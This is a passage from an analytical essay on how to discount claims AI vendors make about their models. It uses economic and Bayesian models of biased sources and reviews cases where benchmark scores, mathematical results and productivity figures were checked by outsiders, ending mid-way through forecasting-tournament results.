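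In this model each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so the most impressive claims are the least precise. A bias of 2 points allows at most five ranges, which are 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 points wide. A bias of 10 points allows only two. With a bias of 25 points or more, a single range covers everything, so the vendor's words carry no information.

The model assumes that the vendor wants readers to be somewhat too optimistic. But a chief executive who wants the highest possible share price wants them to be as optimistic as possible, whatever the truth is. As Wolitzky notes, a sender who always wants the listener to say yes can't convey anything.

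Such a sender may still be believable about comparisons. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. By the same reasoning, a vendor's statement that its model is better at coding than at legal work could deserve more belief than its praise of either skill, unless programmers are its most profitable customers.

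Most public statements by vendors carry some risk, because a company caught in a false claim may lose customers or be sued. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum. At the other end, a source can withhold facts but can't misstate them.

### What silence gives away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may report or conceal each fact about a product but can't lie about it. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

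Suppose ten vendors' models scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on the same test. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each model scored the average, 55, so the five vendors with higher scores gain by publishing. Readers then know that the unpublished scores average only 30, so the vendors with 40 and 50 publish too. That lowers the unpublished average to 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes, and then the one with 20. Only the vendor with the lowest score has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

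This reasoning depends on readers knowing that the vendor has a result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can keep quiet and pass for one with no clear result. In the accounting example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the vendor has run a conclusive test, and that it publishes every good result and no bad ones. Silence then lowers the reader's belief from 0.20 only to 0.11. If the reader knew the vendor had run a conclusive test, silence would lower that belief to zero. Outsiders rarely know which tests a vendor has run on an unreleased model, so they can't infer much from a missing score.

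Publishing also has to be easy, and readers have to be suspicious enough to treat a missing test result as bad news. Many people reading about a new product probably don't notice which tests are missing.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he shows. If a vendor announces a model with eight test results, and the smallest gain over its previous model is 2 points, readers should assume that the vendor's other comparable tests showed gains of 2 points or less.

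### Whether rivals bring out the truth

Competition might protect readers from exaggerated claims, since a vendor's rivals would gladly expose them, much as opposing lawyers look for holes in each other's cases. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when this works if the parties provide verifiable information. A sophisticated reader who knows both the relevant facts and what the parties want may not need competition. For a naive or poorly informed reader, competition generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

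Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the conditions for complete disclosure, which is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. This is plausible for a claim that one company's model beats another's, but much less so for a claim that AI as a whole is advancing quickly. If that second claim were exaggerated, every vendor might prefer not to correct it, and the critics who wanted to expose it might not have the evidence.

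Rivals are also less useful when they can easily misreport the facts. Vaccari (2023) points out that a reader can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively difficult, but in many situations it isn't. Adding a source can even leave the reader knowing less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing verifiable facts is burdensome, each source may disclose less because others are disclosing too.

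### The best of ten

A vendor can mislead readers with a number it measured and reported accurately. Suppose it trains ten equally good variants of a model and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. It then releases the variant with the highest score and publishes that score.

If *F* is the chance that a single measurement falls below some level, the chance that all ten do is *F*¹⁰, which is one half when *F* is about 0.933. With normally distributed errors, that level is 1.5 standard errors, or 3 points, above the true score. The published score, the highest of the ten, therefore has an even chance of being at least 3 points too high. On average it is about 3.1 points too high. The average excess is 1.1 points for the better of two variants and 5.0 points for the best of a hundred.

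The same thing happens in auctions for oil rights, where the bidder who most overestimates the amount of oil tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. A leaderboard of AI models has this problem even if no vendor selects anything, since the top score probably reflects some luck.

When a vendor picks the highest-scoring of several variants, part of that variant's lead is real if the variants' true scores differ. If those true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of its lead over the average variant is luck. The vendor can remove this inflation by retesting the chosen variant on new questions and publishing only the second score.

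A reader who knows about the selection can learn more from the best of ten variants than from one picked at random. The highest of ten scores is inflated by 3.1 points on average, but it varies around that average by only about 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for a single score. Subtracting 3.1 points therefore gives a more accurate estimate. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that such selection helps an informed reader when errors are normally distributed and harms one when they follow an exponential distribution, in which large upward errors are more common. With exponential errors, the best of ten varies by about a quarter more than a single score.

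Readers can use this advantage only if they know how many variants the vendor tried. If they think one and ten are equally likely, the best fixed correction is to subtract 1.5 points. The typical error is then about 2.2 points, which is worse than for a single unselected score. A vendor could fix this by stating the number of variants in one sentence.

### Discounting by a power

Medical statisticians often have to decide how much to trust an older study that is similar to the one they are analysing. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the old study has no influence, and at 1 it counts in full.

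A reader can use the same method to discount a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor itself ran the test with a likelihood ratio of 9 and reported a pass. If the reader raises that ratio to a power of 0.5, it becomes 3, and belief rises from 0.20 to 0.43 instead of 0.69. If the evidence is a set of independent trials, a power of 0.25 makes 200 of the vendor's trials count as 50.

The choice of power can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients and added data from an earlier trial with 823. When the earlier trial had an average power of 0.02, the 95% range for the drug's effect extended well to both sides of zero. At an average power of 0.53, the whole range was on the side of a benefit, but one end was close to zero. In *The Power Prior*, Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues describe the power as the one input that requires subjective judgement. They recommend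 trying several values, including 0 and 1, and allow a different power for each source.

A common method treats the power, which sets the weight of the old data, as unknown and estimates it from the agreement between the old and new results. But *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reports that this method reduces the weight of old data even when they agree perfectly with the new.

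A formula in Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives the best power for predicting new data:

*d*/(2*ND* + *d*)

Here *N* is the number of old observations and *d* is the number of quantities to estimate. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the old and new conditions. It is the average log likelihood ratio between them when the data come from the old conditions.

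Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of the vendor's tidy tasks and 60% of a customer's messier ones. With one success rate to estimate, *d* is 1, and *D* is about 0.0216. A hundred of the vendor's trials are then worth about 19 of the customer's own, and a thousand or even a million are worth only about 23. If the gap were 5 points instead of 10, that limit would be about 94. A customer therefore learns little more from an enormous test under unsuitable conditions than from a modest one under the same conditions.

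The mismatch is hard to know in advance, but Reznik shows that the prediction is only slightly worse if the power is wrong by a factor of two. A more serious weakness is that the formula uses the size of the mismatch but not its direction, even though a customer who knew the vendor's figure was 10 points too high could subtract 10.

*Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* explains that, for normally distributed results, raising the likelihood to a power is the same as dividing the variance by that power. If a vendor reports a score of 80 with a standard error of 2, a power of 0.25 raises the standard error to 4. The reader is then less sure of the score, but it is still centred on the vendor's number, so the method suits a source whose errors could go either way but not a vendor that usually exaggerates.

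### Subtracting the expected bias

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, correct for direction as well. For a reported result *y* with standard error *s*, an expected bias *m* and an uncertainty *u* about that bias, the simplest version of their adjustment gives

estimate = *y* − *m*

variance = *s*² + *u*²

Suppose a vendor reports a score of 80 with a standard error of 2, and a reader expects that score to be about 5 points too high, with a standard deviation of 4. The adjusted estimate is 75, with a standard error of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5. Its 95% range is 66 to 84, compared with the vendor's 76 to 84. Adding more questions to the test would shrink the vendor's standard error but not the reader's uncertainty about the bias, so the combined standard error could never fall below 4.

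The adjustment also changes how the score combines with other evidence. If an outside tester gets 72 with a standard error of 3, the average of the two results, weighted by the inverse of their variances, is about 77.5 without the adjustment and 72.9 with it.

Turner and colleagues got their inputs from a small expert elicitation in a study of injections that stop some pregnant women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Four assessors, who were also the paper's authors, read the eight available studies and agreed on a checklist of each study's possible flaws. Each then privately marked a range for the effect of every flaw, which they judged twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Their opinions differed, though not dramatically, and the team pooled the results.

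Before adjustment, women who had the injections had 0.28 times the odds of forming antibodies (95% range 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, they had 0.25 times the odds (0.11 to 0.56). The variance on the log scale almost tripled, but the treatment looked slightly more effective. Adjusting for bias therefore doesn't always make a result less favourable. Some of the studies had features, such as giving one injection instead of two, that probably made the treatment look weaker than it was. The largest study lost the most influence because its small random error had made it look more reliable than its design justified.

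A panel on AI could use the same procedure on vendors' test results. Turner and colleagues suggest that four or five assessors are enough, and found that each study took about an hour, plus at least an hour of preparation. They say assessors should judge these biases without regard to the size of the result, and ideally without knowing it. The panel could follow this rule by agreeing on a discount for each vendor and type of test before the next results are announced.

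Past results can also supply the inputs. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*, distinguish between adjustments derived from earlier collections of trials and adjustments that experts supply for each trial. For AI, a panel could collect cases in which a vendor and an outsider gave the same model the same test. The average gap between their results would estimate *m*, and the spread of the gaps, after allowing for random error, would estimate *u*. Turner and colleagues complained in 2009 that medical studies of bias reported the average but not the spread, so a panel should record both.

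Turner and colleagues' method doesn't cover selective reporting, which they say analysts should deal with first. A reader of the best-of-ten score would therefore subtract about 3 points for selection before making any other adjustment. The method also treats the biases in different studies as unrelated. In practice, they expect these biases to be positively correlated, so the studies deserve even less weight. Ten results from one vendor very likely share most of their bias, so a panel should adjust them together instead of averaging ten separately adjusted scores.

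Bias adjustment is the better choice for most vendor scores because readers usually have some idea which way the vendor is biased. The power method is a reasonable substitute when they don't.

### Hard cases

A reader can accept a machine-checked proof with almost no trust in its source. Software such as Lean checks every step, and anyone with the file can rerun the check. Suppose a false theorem had a one in 100,000 chance of passing. A reader who had thought the theorem only 1% likely to be true would be about 99.9% sure after a pass, no matter who wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but mathematicians with no ties to the vendor can do that.

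Anyone can check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but doing so doesn't verify the company's account of how it was produced, including the figures of 88 hours and 10,000 agents. Only the proof matters for mathematics, but a panel judging how capable the AI system is also needs to know the time, the cost and the amount of human help. The panel should discount the company's claims about these as it would any other claim from an interested source.

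Sometimes a vendor has reason to understate what its model can do. Suppose a reader gives a 0.20 probability that a model could help someone build a weapon. If the model lacks this ability, there is a 0.98 probability that the vendor will report finding none. If the model has it, that probability is still 0.70, perhaps because the vendor's tests were too easy to reveal it. The vendor's report of finding none therefore lowers the reader's probability only to 0.15.

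If the same vendor reports that the model does have the ability, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15, and belief rises to 0.79. The admission is strong evidence because the vendor would rarely make it falsely. But a reader should check that the admission goes against the vendor's interest. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that the model is powerful, which may appeal to investors. If that appeal raised the chance of a false admission from 0.02 to 0.20, the ratio would be only 1.5, and belief would rise to 0.27.

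News reports that only repeat an announcement add nothing to it, just as panelists who share a source don't add separate evidence. A reader who treated five such reports about the accounting model as separate evidence would reach a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.37. A reporter who arranges an outside test does add evidence. If that test has a likelihood ratio of 9 and its errors are unrelated to the vendor's, a pass raises the probability from 0.37 to 0.84.

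### Whether discounting a source is a fallacy

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who profits from it, and rejecting an argument because of who made it is the ad hominem fallacy. Readers should therefore judge a vendor's published proof or repeatable test on its merits. But when a vendor says that an unreleased model did well on a private test, readers have no argument to examine, only the vendor's testimony, and its value depends on how reliable the vendor is.

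The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a reader who is unsure whether a source is reliable. A reliable source reports the truth. An unreliable one makes the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not it is true. If the source is reliable with probability *r*, the likelihood ratio of the claim is

(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*))/(*a*(1 − *r*))

The accounting example fits this model with *r* = 0.55 and *a* ≈ 0.89, which give the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40. A stake can lower *r* or raise *a*, and either change brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it. In this model, a vendor's financial interest is therefore a reason to learn less from its claim, but never to think the claim less likely than before the vendor made it. A reader who concludes that an AI model must be bad because its maker praised it commits the fallacy.

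A claim also changes how reliable the source seems. After the announcement, the probability that the vendor is reliable falls from 0.55 to 0.22, because the claim was implausible and an unreliable vendor would probably have made it. If the claim turns out to be true, the probability rises only to 0.58, so one confirmed success adds little trust in a vendor that is eager to make announcements. If the claim turns out to be false, the probability falls to zero, which is too harsh for real companies because reliable sources sometimes make honest mistakes.

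*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner, 2009) reports two experiments that tested whether people reason this way. In both, source reliability and argument strength had a roughly multiplicative effect on how convincing people found the argument, as the Bayesian account predicts. The experiments suggest only that ordinary readers already do something similar to the probability calculation, which is what justifies reasoning this way.

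The calculation can still go wrong, because a reader who dislikes a claim can always choose a value of *a* that makes the claim worthless as evidence. Fixing the discount in advance makes this harder, as does applying the same method to critics who have a stake in slow progress.

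## What happened when AI companies' claims were checked

Epoch AI tested models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For the best model it tested from each, it compared its own score with the published one. A panel can use this comparison as a starting point for estimating vendors' bias.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
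|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, but its test was lenient. The standard errors of two to three points mostly reflect luck in which questions the benchmark contains. Vendors and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that luck affects both scores in the same way. The spread of the gaps is a better measure of the noise. Excluding Mistral, which published no score of its own (its figure comes from another evaluator), the seven remaining gaps average 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, which puts the average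 exaggeration between 0.2 and 2.1 points. Vendors probably reported slightly high scores, but by too little to matter for most purposes.

The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per company, and it leaves out at least one much larger gap on the same questions. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI blamed the gap on differences in test settings but couldn't say which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts or other settings.

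Nobody has published a comparable count for claims about unreleased models, mathematical discoveries or productivity. The other cases in this section are well known mainly because somebody disputed them or the stakes were high, so they help show how claims go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### When the setup changes the score

Gaps tend to be larger when a model needs other software to take the test. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source programs, using a scaffold, the software that lets it open files, run code and try again. OpenAI reported that its o1 model fixed 48.9% of the bugs, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured only 30%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in Cuadron's test with 53%, possibly because it had helped to develop the test procedure.

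Epoch AI later found a smaller gap on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 76.3%. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributes the difference to the scaffold.

The outside score can be too low, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. A vendor usually knows how to get the most out of its own model, so its figure may be a fair estimate of what the model can do under good conditions. A standard scaffold is better for comparing companies, but it can make a capable model look weak. Epoch AI itself warns that running a benchmark involves so many choices at every stage that any two scores are hard to compare.

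### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced and mostly unpublished mathematics. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it.

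OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%.

Several things had changed between the two tests. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the version it had tested. A member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use.

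The new problems can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the 290 problems included the original 180, and o3 solved a quarter of the originals (45) and none of the others. It would still have scored 45/290, or about 16%. Chance would rarely lower that score to 10%, so the different model or the smaller amount of computing must account for some of the drop.

At the announcement, an OpenAI researcher said that the 25% came from "aggressive" computing settings, and the company's chart also showed a lower score, close to what Epoch AI later found. The claim was therefore probably true of the system OpenAI tested, but it misled people who thought it described the model they would be able to use. Someone who watched the announcement carefully could have avoided this mistake, although the 25% figure was the one widely repeated.

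### A special version for the leaderboard

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place.

The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

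The GPQA score the company reported for Maverick, by contrast, was only 2.8 points above the one Epoch AI measured. The same company thus made an accurate claim and a badly misleading one about models with the same name. The misleading claim was based on real votes, but those votes were for a model that nobody could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that this was part of a wider practice in which LMArena let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the result they liked best. Meta had tested 27 before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard errors too high through luck. That can account for only a small part of a fall of thirty places, and most of the rest presumably came from the tuning, which made the experimental version more popular with voters.

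Several of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, a vendor with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake too. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis, but not that companies could test several variants before a release, which is the most important point for readers of the ratings.

### Erdős problems and matrix multiplication

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post.

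The solutions were correct, but other people had published them years before. Searching the literature that well is useful, and Bloom would have had nothing to correct if OpenAI had described it that way. A reader who checked only the proofs would have missed that the important part of the claim, that the problems were "unsolved", was false.

Weil later said in an interview, covered in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, that the latest models were "really at the frontier of human abilities". Weil cited progress on GPQA as an example, where GPT-4 had scored 39% and human experts about 70%. Anyone can check a GPQA score, but it is much harder to check whether the score supports the broader claim about human abilities.

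OpenAI's mathematical claims of 2026 held up. One concerned multiplying two large square grids of numbers, or matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for matrices with *n* rows, and decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Doubling the size of the matrices now multiplies the work by about 4.8, down from about 5.2 with the old exponent.

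Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, but OpenAI was right despite its stake in the claim. Readers who had decided after the Erdős episode to ignore OpenAI's announcements about mathematics would have dismissed a correct result. This time OpenAI published an argument that mathematicians could work through. Specialists follow the record for this exponent closely, so they could also easily check whether the method was new.

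### A vendor that claimed too little

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. It also said in the report that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

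METR also saw a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

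The published wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but still gave readers the wrong impression, because an estimate that close to 2, with an error of at least a few tenths, is nearly as likely to be too low as too high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

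The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI. A company has an interest in staying just below such a threshold, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. However, one reading just below it proves little, and Anthropic gave METR the figures that exposed the problem.

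METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

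The part of the evidence that readers can see is a composite of many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of the index | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The starting period also matters, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, so the multiple could be lower than METR's by that standard.

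METR's confidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes largely from material it can't show. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR also didn't use the unreleased models itself. A reader with only the public evidence couldn't rule out an acceleration of 1.1, which would hardly be worth reporting. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

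METR's judgement deserves some trust here because the result surprised its staff. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. His agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he has a stake and Anthropic chose what METR could publish.

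Employees gave a far more dramatic figure for their own work. In informal polls on Slack, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this fits METR's finding surprisingly well. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) The argument has three steps:

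1. Progress depends on training computing and on better algorithms. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the figure to perhaps 10.

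Most of this depends on the assumption in the second step. With a factor of 2.5 for algorithms, researchers' work only has to increase 3.7 times if it accounts for 70% of the result instead of half, but 21 times if it accounts for 30%. The match with the emoji polls could easily be a coincidence, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The share of code that Claude writes is similarly weak evidence of how fast the research is going. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the output of code, according to a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa. A larger increase would mean that researchers had changed what they do, for example by coding many more experiments, some of which may not be worth much.

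### What people report about their own speed

The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

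The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

None of these programmers was selling an AI model, so a financial stake can't explain the error. They may have noticed how quickly AI produced code and underestimated the time they spent waiting for it and correcting it. The result applies to early 2025 models and to people working on large projects they already knew, so it is not good evidence that AI slows programmers down today.

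In February 2026, METR reported new data on how AI affects developers' speed, from a follow-up with more people and newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster. Both results were compatible with no effect. The trial had also become hard to run. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated AI's benefit. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger but couldn't tell from its data how large it was.

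This history affected how METR read Anthropic's own figures. The company's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as part of its case about how much AI was speeding up research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

OpenAI published a survey of scientists in November 2026. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports in a heading that 98% of those surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The accompanying paper (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) lists an OpenAI affiliation for all three authors.

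The 98% includes everyone who expected AI to speed up a discovery at all, presumably even by a week. Scientists were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 244 of the 250 who answered expected it sooner with AI. More informatively, 72% expected a gain of at least three years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). No one can check these answers, because no one can observe how long the same discovery would have taken without AI. The respondents had also applied for free access to an advanced version of ChatGPT and then chosen to take a survey about AI, so they probably think better of AI than scientists in general do.

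They also estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. About 45% of respondents said they had to spend time checking or correcting the answers. A Chinese news account of *Nature*'s coverage, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. If the scientists misjudged their speed by the same factor as METR's programmers (119/80, or about 1.5), their 1.9 would shrink to about 1.3. There is no particular reason to think the factor carries over, but the calculation shows how much of the reported gain could be an error of perception.

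Google's survey, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller speedup. Over 600 scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours, the same work would have taken about 52 hours without AI, or 1.16 times as long. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and OpenAI's figure averages eight kinds of research work and may not reflect how much time each one takes. Even so, the responses put the speedup from AI at 16% in Google's survey and 90% in OpenAI's.

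OpenAI's paper is more useful where it relies on records of what scientists did, which don't depend on how productive they felt. It analysed 580,186 messages from 1,819 scientists over about a month. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, while requests for AI to do research from start to finish made up 0.4%. An automatic classifier sorted the messages, and for privacy reasons nobody read them to check the results.

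### What set the accurate claims apart

Which company made a claim is a poor guide to whether it will hold up. OpenAI was wrong about the Erdős problems but right about matrix multiplication, and one of Meta's two scores for Llama 4 Maverick was much more reliable than the other.

How easily others can check a claim matters more. Anyone with access to a model can rerun GPQA in a day or so, and a vendor that inflated its score by ten points would soon have to explain the difference. This is probably one reason the gaps in Epoch AI's table are so small. But outsiders can check only what the vendor releases, so they can't use a public model to confirm a score that a different version got with more computing power.

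It is harder to tell from outside who controlled a test, because an independent organization's name on an evaluation doesn't mean that it did most of the testing. Anthropic's documentation includes METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR openly says that it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Such an assessment can still catch inconsistencies and draw on METR's knowledge of other models, but a panel shouldn't count it as a second measurement of those 212 scores.

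Selective release did more damage in these cases than false numbers. The o3 and Llama 4 scores were both real, so a rule against misreporting results would not have prevented either one. A panel would do better to count only scores for the exact version that customers can use, and to record all others as claims about a prototype.

Panels shouldn't always correct vendors' claims downward, because a vendor's interest can change with its audience. Anthropic, for example, told readers of its August risk report that it had not reached a factor of 2, then told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its models improved in between, so the change in wording may not be due to the change in audience. A panel should still ask what a vendor stood to gain from each number before deciding which way to adjust it.

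These cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. For example, a company that controls a test can also choose which results to publish. The sample also leaves out claims that nobody could check. Those are the claims for which a panel most needs to know how much to discount what the company says.

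## Who forecast AI progress better, insiders or outsiders

Outsiders can often check a claim about a current model within weeks, but nobody can score a forecast until its date arrives. Enough dates have now passed to compare forecasters. Since 2022, AI has progressed faster than most people outside the AI companies expected, and the heads of those companies appear to have made more accurate forecasts. This complicates the case for keeping vendors' staff off a panel.

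### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among them, while *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The organizer's count is presumably right.

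By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The best-known result rests on four of them, about scores on three benchmarks and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
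|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

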